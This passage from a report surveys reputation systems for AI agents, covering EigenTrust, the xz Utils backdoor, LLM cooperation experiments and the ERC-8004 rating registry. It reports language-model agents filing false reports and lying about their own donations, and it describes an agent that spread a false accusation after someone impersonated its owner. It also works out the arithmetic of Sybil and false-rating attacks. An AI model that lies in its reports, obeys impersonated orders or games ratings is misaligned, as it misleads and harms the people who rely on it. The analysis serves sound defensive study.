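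Under the original rule, a new name helps only those with more failures than successes. After ten good deliveries, the workshop's purchasing agent has a score of 11/12, or 0.92. The wrong brake discs lower this to 11/13, or 0.85, which is well above a newcomer's 0.50. The supplier's own rule was harsher, since it cut the agent's limit to 50 euros while newcomers got 100. A supplier can avoid rewarding whitewashing by never treating an identity with a bad record worse than a new one, but then it has to give newcomers very little.

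The beta rule also gives every deal the same weight, whether it was worth 8 euros or 8,000, and regardless of who gave the rating. Twelve invented suppliers in a Sybil attack could therefore raise a new agent's score from 0.50 to 0.93 in an afternoon.

### EigenTrust

Users of file-sharing networks downloaded files directly from each other's computers, called peers, and malicious peers offered fake or infected files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, presents a reputation score for these networks that gives more weight to the opinions of peers that are themselves trusted.

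Each peer scores every peer it downloads from by subtracting the number of unsatisfactory downloads from the number of satisfactory ones. It sets negative scores to zero, then divides each score by the total so that the trust it gives to others adds up to 1. A peer that claims a thousand good downloads from a friend therefore has no more trust to give than any other peer.

The network puts these shares in a matrix C, in which the entry in row i and column j is the share of peer i's trust that goes to peer j. It then updates a list t of everyone's scores again and again:

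new t = (1 − a) Cᵀ t + a p

Cᵀ is the matrix C with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying Cᵀ by t adds up the trust that each peer receives, weighted by the scores of the peers who give it. The list p contains the pre-trusted peers, such as those run by the network's designers. In every round, they receive a fixed fraction a of all trust.

Suppose Ana runs the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.2. She downloaded four good files and one bad one from Ben, a difference of 3, and two good files and one bad one from Cleo, a difference of 1. She therefore gives 0.75 of her trust to Ben and 0.25 to Cleo. Ben has received good files only from Ana, so he gives her all of his trust. Cleo divides hers equally between Ana and Ben.

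At the start, Ana has all the trust. After one step, Ben has 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, Cleo has 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and Ana has only her fixed 0.2. In the next step, Ana gets 0.8 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.76, while Ben has 0.20 and Cleo 0.04. The changes shrink with each step, and the scores settle at the values in the first row of this table. The other rows show what happens if some peers lie.

| Situation | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
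|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates honestly | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Cleo praises only Ben | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Ben and Cleo praise only each other | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| The same, but Ana trusts neither | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Cleo's lie has little effect because her own score is low. If Ana has never had a good file from Ben or Cleo, their praise for each other does not raise their scores. But once they have earned her trust with good files, they can pass it back and forth and together end up with 80 percent of the total. Ana keeps her 0.2 only because she is pre-trusted.

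In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced the number of fake downloads, even when up to 70 percent of the peers belonged to a malicious group. Its trust scores settled in fewer than ten rounds in a network of 1,000 peers. But Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) found that it performed poorly when two kinds of malicious peers cooperated in an attack. For example, some peers could earn trust by serving good files, then pass that trust to others that served bad ones.

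The scores also have no absolute meaning. They always add up to 1, so an average peer has a score of 0.01 in a network of 100 and 0.001 in a network of 1,000. They can help a user choose between two peers, but they don't show whether either is good enough. A peer gives zero trust both to strangers and to peers that have cheated it. This keeps newcomers from having an advantage over known cheats, but it treats honest newcomers just as badly.

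### MG-EigenTrust and records from other fields

A good record in one kind of work may be misleading in another. An agent that writes product descriptions well may be poor at checking code for security flaws, or its operator may have built up a good record on easy work to misuse it later. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts EigenTrust to networks of AI agents with this problem in mind.

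MG-EigenTrust, a version of EigenTrust, calculates a separate score for each topic. It replaces the fixed list of pre-trusted peers with starting values based on an agent's deposit, called its stake, and its scores in other topics. A score from another topic counts for more if the two topics are similar, and for less if the agent's conduct varies widely between topics. If someone proves that an agent has committed fraud, the agent loses some or all of its stake, a penalty known as slashing.

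Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with five topics. The attackers first built a reputation for generating code, through good service and false praise from accomplices. They then moved to code review and security, where they provided bad service. The table gives the attackers' success rate and return on investment, where a negative return means a loss.

| Method of choosing an agent | Attack success | Attackers' return |
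|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.218 | 3.35 |
| One EigenTrust score for all topics | 0.376 | 6.52 |
| Separate EigenTrust scores for each topic | 0.216 | 3.32 |
| MG-EigenTrust | 0.029 | −0.80 |
| MG-EigenTrust without slashing | 0.333 | 5.66 |

With a single score for all topics, the attackers did better than if users had chosen at random. In an ordinary attack within one topic, the same algorithm reduced attack success to 0.039, compared with 0.141 for random choice. The damage therefore came from applying an agent's reputation to a topic where the agent had not earned it.

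Most of MG-EigenTrust's improvement came from slashing, its financial penalty, and the scores contributed little. Without slashing, the method did worse than random choice. The other methods in the comparison had no financial penalties. Removing the weight for similar topics or the check for consistent conduct made almost no difference, but Zhang and colleagues note that code generation and code review are closely related, so this was a weak test of both features.

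Slashing also depends on proof, which the simulation supplied. When only a quarter of bad services produced proof, attack success rose to 0.087 and the attackers made a small profit. In practice, it may be hard to prove that a reviewer missed a security flaw on purpose. The false-positive rate was 0.55, which would normally mean the system flagged more than half of the honest agents. Zhang and colleagues accept that real use would require better thresholds, appeals and human oversight.

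In a separate part of their proposal, agents with a good reputation may post a smaller stake, but the loss from slashing must always at least equal the most an agent could gain from one attack. Otherwise, an agent could build up a reputation, reduce its stake and then cheat once on a large scale.

### The xz Utils backdoor

Someone carried out such a plan against xz Utils, a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained the project for years, largely alone and unpaid. In 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements.

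| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first harmless patch to the project's mailing list |
| April to June 2022 | Accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complain about slow progress, and Kumar calls for a new maintainer |
| 29 June 2022 | Collin writes that Jia Tan is practically a co-maintainer already |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan adds changes directly to the project's code |
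| 18 March 2023 | Jia Tan publishes a release, version 5.4.2, for the first time |
| 23 and 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan hides malicious code in test files and publishes version 5.6.0, which activates it |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes version 5.6.1, also with the backdoor |
| 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, describes the backdoor on a public security mailing list |

On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads a library from xz Utils. The backdoor altered that program so that anyone with a particular private key could run commands on the machine. Freund found it because logins on his test system took about half a second longer than expected. By then, the two backdoored versions had reached mainly test and fast-moving editions of Linux, and most servers did not yet run them.

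Identity checks would not have stopped the release, because the same account had done the earlier work and Collin had given it the right to publish. The account had earned that right gradually through its record, which is how reputation systems are meant to work.

A score would have confirmed Collin's good opinion of Jia Tan. With 200 accepted contributions and no failures, for example, the beta rule would have given 201/202, or 0.995. The two releases with the backdoor would at first have counted as further successes. After Freund's message, they would have counted as failures, but 200 successes and 2 failures would still have given 201/204, or 0.985, because the rule ignores how serious a failure is. An honest contributor with 20 accepted patches and no failures would have scored lower, at 21/22, or 0.95.

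EigenTrust would have done no better. Collin would have been the obvious pre-trusted participant, and he trusted Jia Tan, as Ana trusted Ben. Separate scores for each kind of work might have delayed the attack, because a good record of writing patches would not have counted towards publishing releases. But Jia Tan had also published releases for almost a year, with no known backdoor in any before 5.6.0.

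A record could have helped Collin judge the people who pressured him. Kumar and Ens had no history of contributions, so a score would have given their complaints little weight. Many observers later suspected that they were working with Jia Tan, but a score could not have established that.

Slashing would also have been a weak deterrent, because a backdoor in a large share of the world's servers could be worth far more than any deposit a volunteer project could demand. After the disclosure, GitHub, which hosted the code, suspended Jia Tan's account and, temporarily, Collin's.

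The project could have limited the damage by requiring a second person to approve each release, like the countersignature on large purchase orders in PolicyMaker. That person would have needed to inspect the release itself, because the script that activated the backdoor was in the archive that Jia Tan published but not in the project's public code. Comparing the two would have shown the difference, but such archives normally contain some extra generated files, so the reviewer would still have had to read the script.

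## Experiments with language-model agents that judge each other

Lasse Collin formed his opinion of Jia Tan by reading the patches, without calculating a score. Language-model agents can similarly describe another agent's conduct in words, pass the description on and take it into account later. Two research groups have used simple games to test whether these agents cooperate more when others judge them and remember the judgement.

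### RepuNet

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of language-model agents (multi-agent systems, or MASs). RepuNet prompts each agent's language model to form and revise opinions, rather than using a formula like the beta rule or EigenTrust.

Suppose an agent called Emma has played against one called Liam. Emma's model writes a short description of Liam's conduct and rates him from −1 to 1. The model is prompted to consider how trustworthy, helpful and competent he was, along with any opinion it already had of him. Ren and colleagues call the result a peer-reputation. Peer-reputation is closer to standing, because each agent keeps its own opinion of Liam and two agents may disagree.

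Emma also assesses her own reputation, based on her assigned character and what happened in the encounter. The designers hoped this would encourage agents to protect their reputations. Emma then decides whether to keep Liam as a possible partner for later rounds.

If Emma is pleased or annoyed with Liam, she may gossip about him to another agent. The listener rates the gossip's credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account Emma's reputation and how much past gossip it has found unreliable. It then revises its opinion of Liam and may drop him as a partner. Gossip can't create a link to an agent the listener has never met.

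Twenty agents played three games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.
- In the energy game, agents choose whether to join a voluntary programme that reduces electricity use. Joining helps the community but is inconvenient. Agents can change their minds after every five rounds of conversation.
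- In the investment game, one agent proposes how to share the proceeds of an investment. If the other agrees and hands over the money, it doubles, and the first agent can then keep its promise or break it.

Ren and colleagues ran each game five times with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They stopped each run once the cooperation rate settled, so the number of rounds varied. They also removed parts of RepuNet to see which mattered. The table gives the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds.

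| What the agents could do | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Form reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The agents in the last row could still remember past events and form links with each other, but they lacked the prompts that turn memories into a judgement of each partner. Memory alone was therefore not enough to sustain cooperation, at least with this model. In the prisoner's dilemma, RepuNet also raised cooperation with two other models, from 10 to 95 percent with Qwen3 plus and from 25 to 95 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

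Cooperation also affected whom the agents dealt with. In the runs that Ren and colleagues illustrate, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and those with bad reputations became isolated. Agents that cooperated more had better reputations in all three games. This is unsurprising, since the agents were prompted to rate each other partly on how cooperative they are.

Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points when agents could already form reputations. With 20 agents that could meet repeatedly, first-hand experience may have been enough. The gossip may also have contained few useful warnings, because about 90 percent of it was positive in the energy game. Results for gossip alone varied widely between runs. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20 percent without reputations, but their figures support this only for agents that also could not gossip.

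### Ten altruists

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, criticize RepuNet for placing altruists in the population. The character descriptions that Ren and colleagues published do describe ten of the 20 agents as altruistic or devoted to their community, and the other ten as self-interested.

These altruists can't explain the whole result, because the groups without RepuNet also included them, and cooperation there fell to between 9 and 19 percent. The self-interested agents must also have changed their behavior. If every agent played equally often and the altruists always cooperated, an overall rate of 93 percent would mean that the self-interested agents cooperated 86 percent of the time.

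But the altruists may have been necessary to get cooperation started. Ren and colleagues did not run the games without them, so their experiment does not show whether reputation would work among agents that all put their own interests first. This matters for agents that deal with strangers, because a supplier has no reason to assume that half of its customers' agents have instructions to be kind.

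Zhu and colleagues therefore gave every agent the same description, a "self-interested, far-sighted, rational agent" that cares about others' gains only if they increase its own. This removes the altruists, but the starting point still isn't neutral, because reputation works on agents that value the future, and describing them as "far-sighted" is an instruction to do so.

### ALIGN

Zhu and colleagues built ALIGN, a system in which agents judge each other through public messages. Its main test is a donation game with nine agents. In each round, a donor can give up 1 point so that another agent receives 5. The same two agents never meet twice, so the recipient cannot return the favour. A donor can gain from its generosity only if other agents hear about it.

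After each round in ALIGN, the recipient writes a message of up to 150 words about the donor in one of five tones: praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or criticism. The message goes into a permanent log that all agents can read. The next donor's model reads the log, compares it with its own experience and decides whether the current recipient deserves help. ALIGN doesn't convert the log into a score. One agent complained that "Max's repeated defection, including in this round, undermines trust" and called for harsh criticism to deter him. A numerical score could record Max's defections but not the suggested response to them.

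A short calculation shows when generosity should pay. Let γ be the value an agent places on a point in the next round, compared with a point now. An agent alternates between giving and receiving. If everyone reports truthfully and helps only agents with a clean record, an agent that always gives can expect

−1 + 5γ − γ² + 5γ³ − … = (5γ − 1) / (1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses to give saves 1 point, but nobody helps it afterwards, so it gets 0. Giving is therefore better whenever γ is above 0.2, and at γ = 0.5 it is worth 2 points. Without messages, nobody learns who gave, so a selfish agent should never give. It should also never give if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last round a donor has no reputation to protect, so it refuses, which removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the start.

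Even when agents can exchange messages and the game has no known end, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If every agent ignores the log, refusing is again the best choice. Zhu and colleagues tested which outcome language models would reach. Each game lasted 36 rounds, but in the open-ended version the researchers told agents in the prompt that it would continue indefinitely. The table shows how often donors gave with γ at 0.99, averaged over five runs.

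| Model | No messages, open-ended | Messages, open-ended | Messages, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |

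With no altruists present, public messages increased giving with all eight models. The averages for Gemini and Qwen are uncertain, with standard errors above 20 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues class the last four models in the table as reasoning models. These models gave only when a good reputation could benefit them, while GPT-4o mini and Llama often gave even when the end was known. The pattern mostly held at lower values of γ. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never gave at γ = 0.1 but gave 80 percent of the time at γ = 0.5, while GPT-4o mini always gave at both values. Kimi was an exception among the reasoning models, giving about half the time at γ = 0.1.

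The main RepuNet experiments used GPT-4o mini, which responded weakly to incentives in these tests. Its conduct also depends heavily on the set-up. Without reputation or messages, it cooperated 9 percent of the time in RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma and 91 percent of the time in a similar game by Zhu and colleagues, which differed in payoffs, characters and number of agents. Both experiments support the claim that an agent's standing can change its conduct in a small game, but the size of the effect in one game is a poor predictor of its size in another.

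The prompts in the main ALIGN runs also explained how to check whether a strategy is stable in the game-theoretic sense. Without this hint, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini gave every time, but Llama's giving rate fell from 94 to 58 percent and Kimi's from 73 to 46 percent. Gemini's rose from 60 to 91 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the hint was not the main cause of cooperation. This is convincing for the strongest models but less so for the others. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

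### Words, signals and product quality

To test whether the wording of messages mattered, Zhu and colleagues let recipients send only a 0 or a 1. When the agents had no agreed meaning for these signals, o4-mini's rate of giving fell from 98 to 20 percent and Llama's from 94 to 10 percent. Donors reasoned that a signal nobody could interpret would not earn them help.

In another version, all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. Both DeepSeek models, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini gave at least 99 percent of the time, as often as with full messages or slightly more often. The other four models gave less often than with full messages, and Qwen fell from 69 to 36 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals cannot fully replace language. But for half of the models, one digit worked just as well once all agents knew what it meant. Weaker models may benefit from an explanation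 of why conduct was good or bad.

A simulated market with six sellers and six buyers is closer to the bicycle supplier's situation. Sellers choose between high and low quality, and low quality is cheaper to produce. Buyers can order a customized product, order a standard one or refuse to buy. They gain the most from a customized product of high quality but gain nothing from one of low quality, so ordering a customized product requires more trust. Afterwards, the buyer can post a public review.

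With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 percent and the share of customized purchases from 8 to 95 percent. A better record therefore led buyers to accept riskier terms, much as the supplier raises the limit on its invoices. The effect varied by model. With Kimi, the share of high-quality products rose from 26 to 99 percent, but buyers chose customized products only 38 percent of the time. With GPT-4o mini, reviews raised the share of high-quality products only from 0 to 13 percent and did not improve the agents' combined earnings.

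### False reports

ALIGN does not check whether messages are true, and some were false even though nobody had told the agents to lie. A Qwen agent received a donation from an agent called Jack, then reported that Jack had refused to give and advised everyone to stop helping him. A Gemini agent praised Jack for a donation he had not made.

Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that gave nothing, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. The researchers attribute this to agents comparing the public reports with their own experience. Two attackers are a mild test, though, because someone mounting a Sybil attack can create dozens.

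In a further test, donors could report on their own conduct alongside the recipient's message.

| Model | Giving, recipient reports only | Giving, donor reports too | Donors' honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
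| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Zhu and colleagues describe ALIGN as robust for most models, which is fair for five of the eight. With the other three, cooperation largely or completely collapsed. One Qwen donor reasoned that it had no record yet and that other agents might not know which of two conflicting reports to believe, so it could keep its point and claim to have given it away. Such donors earned less in total than they would have in a cooperative group.

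Recipients in this game also have little reason to lie, because in the mathematical argument for cooperation, a recipient earns the same whatever it reports. A real supplier might want to damage a competitor or avoid a refund, so its reports would need more scrutiny.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case of false gossip outside a game. A researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash, claimed that a named person was planning to harm others, and told Ash to warn as many people and agents as possible. Ash emailed its full mailing list and other contacts. It also tried to publish the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but couldn't because its account was temporarily suspended. The damage to the named person's reputation began when Ash failed to verify the researcher's identity and accepted the order. One case isn't enough to estimate how often agents would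 do this.

Wu and Silva (2026) found in *Gossip Agents* that how far gossip spread also affected cooperation among agents without language models, which learned by trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning).

### Fixed names and no principals

In both RepuNet and ALIGN, the experimenters assign each agent a permanent name. Criticism of an agent named Max stays with Max for the rest of the game, because no agent can return under a new name. Nobody has to check a key or a credential, so neither experiment tests how to establish an agent's identity.

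Outside such a game, an agent can whitewash, which means escaping a bad record by taking a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses this choice with economic theory and finds conditions under which reputation alone cannot prevent it, though a financial penalty can change the agent's incentives. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates an online market and asks a seller with many bad reviews whether it would reset its identity. The seller's answer is weaker evidence than its behaviour would be if it could actually change its name.

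In the results above, all the agents in each game except the scripted attackers also ran on the same model. A real market would mix models, and an agent that weighs incentives could easily exploit one that gives regardless of them. Zhu and colleagues list differences in agents' abilities among the conditions future work should cover.

The agents also have no principals, so nobody has delegated a budget or a set of permitted actions to them. They play for their own points. In such a game, the workshop's purchasing agent would have no 500-euro limit. The game would include only the other side's decision, R(s), so it could not test what happens when an agent has a good record but also a limit that only the workshop can raise.

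An agent that behaves badly loses partners or donations but keeps its permissions. An agent that everyone in RepuNet has dropped is still allowed to make the same moves if it finds someone to play with. It might not find anyone in a group of 20, but it probably would in a large market.

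## ERC-8004: a public registry of agents and ratings

Outside an experiment, someone has to name agents and keep records of their conduct. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone register an agent and almost anyone rate it. The first registries went live on 29 January 2026.

A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, so that no single party can rewrite it. Some blockchains run smart contracts, which are programs that anyone can call for a small fee called gas. The ERC-8004 registries are smart contracts. People and agents call them from a wallet, which is a pair of cryptographic keys with a public address. Creating a wallet is free, and one person can have thousands.

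Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). They counted over 170,000 registered agents but concluded that the ratings did not yet give a stranger a sound reason to trust any of them.

### The three registries

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token. The token has the same format as the digital collectibles known as NFTs, and whoever holds it owns the agent. An agent's full identifier also includes the blockchain and the registry, because agents on different blockchains can have the same number.

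The token points to a registration file, which can sit on an ordinary website or on the blockchain itself. The file holds:

- the agent's name, description and image;
- the addresses where others can reach its services;
- its registrations on other blockchains;
- optionally, the kinds of evidence it offers for its trustworthiness, and whether it accepts payments through x402, a protocol for paying for web requests.

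The registry shows which file belongs to which agent. It can't guarantee that the services listed in the file work or that they are harmless, as an earlier draft of the Ethereum standard states.

The file doesn't contain a delegation either. If the bicycle workshop registered its purchasing agent, the supplier could look up the agent's number and ratings but would need a separate signed grant to learn about the 500-euro limit. A participant in the standard's official discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, argued, "Identity should not become authority. Reputation should not become permission." Other participants are working on separate standards for signed mandates.

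The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work. An agent's owner would name a validator and provide a link to the work, and the validator would answer with a number from 0 to 100. Some validators might repeat the task after putting down a deposit that they would lose if they lied. Others might check a proof from secure hardware that a particular program ran, or a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the output.

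So far, the Validation Registry is mainly a specification. At the launch in January, Live Bitcoin News reported that it was still under technical review and closed to users. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the blockchain infrastructure company Alchemy, reports that by September the developers had withdrawn it to rework it with specialists in secure hardware. Teams that need validation now arrange it with individual providers. In the discussion thread, the operator of a service that judges whether planned actions are sound objected that the service's score of 78, which is an opinion, would look the same in the registry as a 78 from a validator that had repeated a computation.

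The standard is still a draft, although Singh counts more than twenty networks that run its identity and reputation registries. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that there were over 550,000 registered identities by October 2026, about three times as many as in the data Xiong and colleagues collected.

### Who may leave a rating

The designers have loosened the rules for rating agents over time. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent that accepted a task to authorize the client to rate it. A later draft kept this requirement, as a signed permission, and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live contracts have neither restriction. Quicknode (2026), which runs a public explorer for the registries, documents the fields of a rating: the agent's number, a value and its number of decimal places, two tags, the address of the service,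 and a link to a file with details.

Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the operators the owner has authorized. Reviewers can revoke their own ratings, but a revoked rating stays visible. Anyone can reply to a rating, for example to show that the agent has paid a refund.

Under the old rule, an agent decided who could rate it, so it could leave out customers who were likely to complain. It could also authorize its owner's other wallets, which is why the later draft described the permission as only partly preventing spam. Dropping the permission allowed ratings from dissatisfied customers, but also from people who had never been customers.

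Some early ratings have little to do with an agent's work. On 30 January 2026, agent 14645 on Ethereum received 80 points with a comment that praised the standard for changing the industry, according to Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026). The record has no tags and mentions no task or payment. About half an hour later, the agent received 84 points with a comment that praised "the feedback from the AI agent". Each record is numbered as its reviewer's first for this agent, so the two came from different wallets. In June, a reviewer on Base gave another agent 83 points for accuracy. The reviewer had looked at the agent's registration, checked its description and confirmed that it responded, but these steps would not show whether its answers were accurate.

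### Why the contract stores no official score

The Reputation Registry stores each rating separately. A contract function can return the number of ratings and their mean for a set of reviewers, which the caller must choose. The caller may also filter by tag. The Docs.rs documentation for the *erc8004* software library warns developers that the list of reviewers must not be empty, because an unfiltered summary would be open to Sybil attacks.

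ERC-8004 deliberately leaves out an official score. According to Singh, participants in the early discussion argued that a single official number would invite gaming and give too much power to whoever defined it. Services share only the raw ratings and can weigh them differently. Quicknode, for example, calculates its score only from unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 whose main tag is on its list of score-like tags, so another explorer could reach a different score for the same agent.

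The registry supplies a public record, but each relying party has to work out an agent's standing for itself. The relying party also has to decide what that standing allows the agent to do, because the standard doesn't connect ratings to permissions.

### When an agent changes hands

Suppose the workshop's purchasing agent has ten good ratings, and the workshop closes and sells the agent's token. The registry clears the payment wallet when the token is transferred, but the ratings stay. The buyer can link the token to a new registration file for an agent that runs on a different model. A supplier who looks up the agent will see the ten good ratings, although neither the new owner nor the new software was involved in the dealings that were rated.

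A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread objected early on that ratings of an agent do not guarantee the same results after someone has bought or traded it. Singh likewise warns that an owner may have bought a clean record instead of earning it. Buying a record is the reverse of whitewashing, and it also lets a newcomer escape the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe if an old identity is cheap enough.

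One argument for allowing transfers is that an owner who can sell a good record has a reason to protect it until the sale, even if they are about to leave the market. But a buyer who intends to cheat may value the record as highly as an honest buyer does.

Every transfer of a token is public, so a supplier could ignore all ratings from before the latest transfer. This would sometimes be too harsh, because platforms often register agents and then hand the tokens to their users. Xiong and colleagues found that one account associated with the platform Nookplot had passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 tokens, each to a different address. The rule would also miss some sales, because an owner can sell the private key of the wallet that holds the token, or the company that controls the wallet, without transferring the token.

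*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's registrations on several blockchains, makes its main identity token non-transferable. An owner therefore can't sell the token openly but can still sell the key that controls it. Buying the key is riskier, because the seller may have kept a copy.

Old ratings can also mislead without a sale, as Singh points out, if the owner updates the agent's model.

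### What people had registered by May 2026

The study by Xiong and colleagues covers 173,473 registrations.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29% | 83% | 27% |
| Valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
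| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Many registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 446 transactions registered 15,607 agents in batches, nearly half of the total. An owner may have good reason to reserve an identity before the agent is ready, but few owners later completed their registrations. Those who added a missing link usually did so within a day.

BNB Smart Chain had the most valid files, but owners had copied many of them from templates. The same description of a trading agent appears in the files of 49,187 agents, almost all on that blockchain.

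The figures of 3, 4 and 15 percent are only rough estimates of the share of agents that work. Xiong and colleagues counted a service if the file declared one, whether or not it responded, so the true shares may be lower. But they also treated a file as invalid unless one field exactly matched the standard's wording, which may have excluded some working agents.

The ratings also went to agents that would have been hard to use. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file, so customers had no way to contact them through the registry. A separate analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that agents rarely rated each other and that most feedback came from ordinary wallets.

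Ratings do not move between blockchains either, so an agent with a long record on Base starts with none on another network. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found practically no correlation between their two scores (0.05, where 1 is perfect correlation). Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

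### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average rating must meet before a stranger can rely on it:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest reviewers cannot move the average wherever they like.
- Each rating reflects a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
- Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain from it.

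They tested the plain mean of all ratings, the simplest score a reader could compute, and concluded that it met none of the four.

The ratings fail the first condition because reviewers may use any tag and any scale. On Base, 732 entries tagged "revenues" record amounts from 50 to 4,971, presumably in dollars. If one client gives an agent 90 points for quality and another records revenue of 1,600, the agent's mean rating is 845.

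Selecting a single tag would solve this problem, but reviewers don't always use the same scale under one tag. Of the 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum, half are 4 or lower and a quarter are 86 or higher, so some reviewers were probably rating out of 5 and others out of 100. A satisfied customer's 4 out of 5 would then count as a very low score. The designers left tags open so that developers could record anything from response times to trading profits, but a higher number is worse for response times.

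On Ethereum, 98.7 percent of ratings had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. The share was 99.3 percent on Base and, after rounding, 100 percent on BNB Smart Chain. These ratings may still be genuine, since a real customer may not have bothered to attach evidence. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had paid anyone during the study period with the kind of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2 percent had. The others may have used free services or paid in some other way.

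### Moving the mean

An attacker who can enter any number needs only one rating. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and the attacker wants a mean of τ. The existing ratings add up to nm. With one more rating, v, the new mean is (nm + v) / (n + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

If an agent has ten ratings that average 80, a single rating of 190 raises the mean to 90 (11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190), and a single rating of −800 lowers it to 0. More honest ratings do not prevent the attack, because the attacker can choose a more extreme value. The agent with the most ratings in the study had 1,552, with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that mean to 0. The contract accepts values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, before it applies the decimal places.

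A reader can defend against this by ignoring any rating outside the range from 0 to 100. The attacker then has to submit several ratings at the maximum, vmax. With k of them, the mean is (nm + k × vmax) / (n + k). To reach τ, the attacker needs

k = n(τ − m) / (vmax − τ), rounded up

In the same example, 10 × (90 − 80) / (100 − 90) = 10, so the attacker needs ten false ratings of 100 to raise the mean to 90. The 20 ratings then total 800 + 1,000 = 1,800, which averages 90. Raising the mean to 95 would take 30 false ratings, because each 100 is only 5 points above that target.

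Most agents have far fewer than ten ratings. For tags that appeared to use a scale from 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one false rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 percent of agents needed five or fewer.

Damaging a competitor can be easier than promoting an agent. If ratings must be between 0 and 100, an attacker needs n(m − τ) / τ ratings of 0, rounded up, to lower the mean of n existing ratings from m to τ or below. For an agent with 100 ratings that average 95, six ratings of 0 lower the mean to below 90. Raising the mean of 100 ratings by the same five points, from 85 to 90, takes 50 false ratings of 100.

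The median fee per rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base, so the ten false ratings in the example would cost about three cents on Base.

Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a false rating with what agents on Base had earned through x402. Among agents with at least one payment they could trace, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one false rating. The comparison is loose, because an agent's total earnings are not the profit from a false rating, and they did not establish that anyone had lost money through one. They also left out payments they could not assign to a single agent. But a false rating costs a fraction of a cent, so almost any gain would make manipulation worthwhile.

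### Reviewers with the same funder

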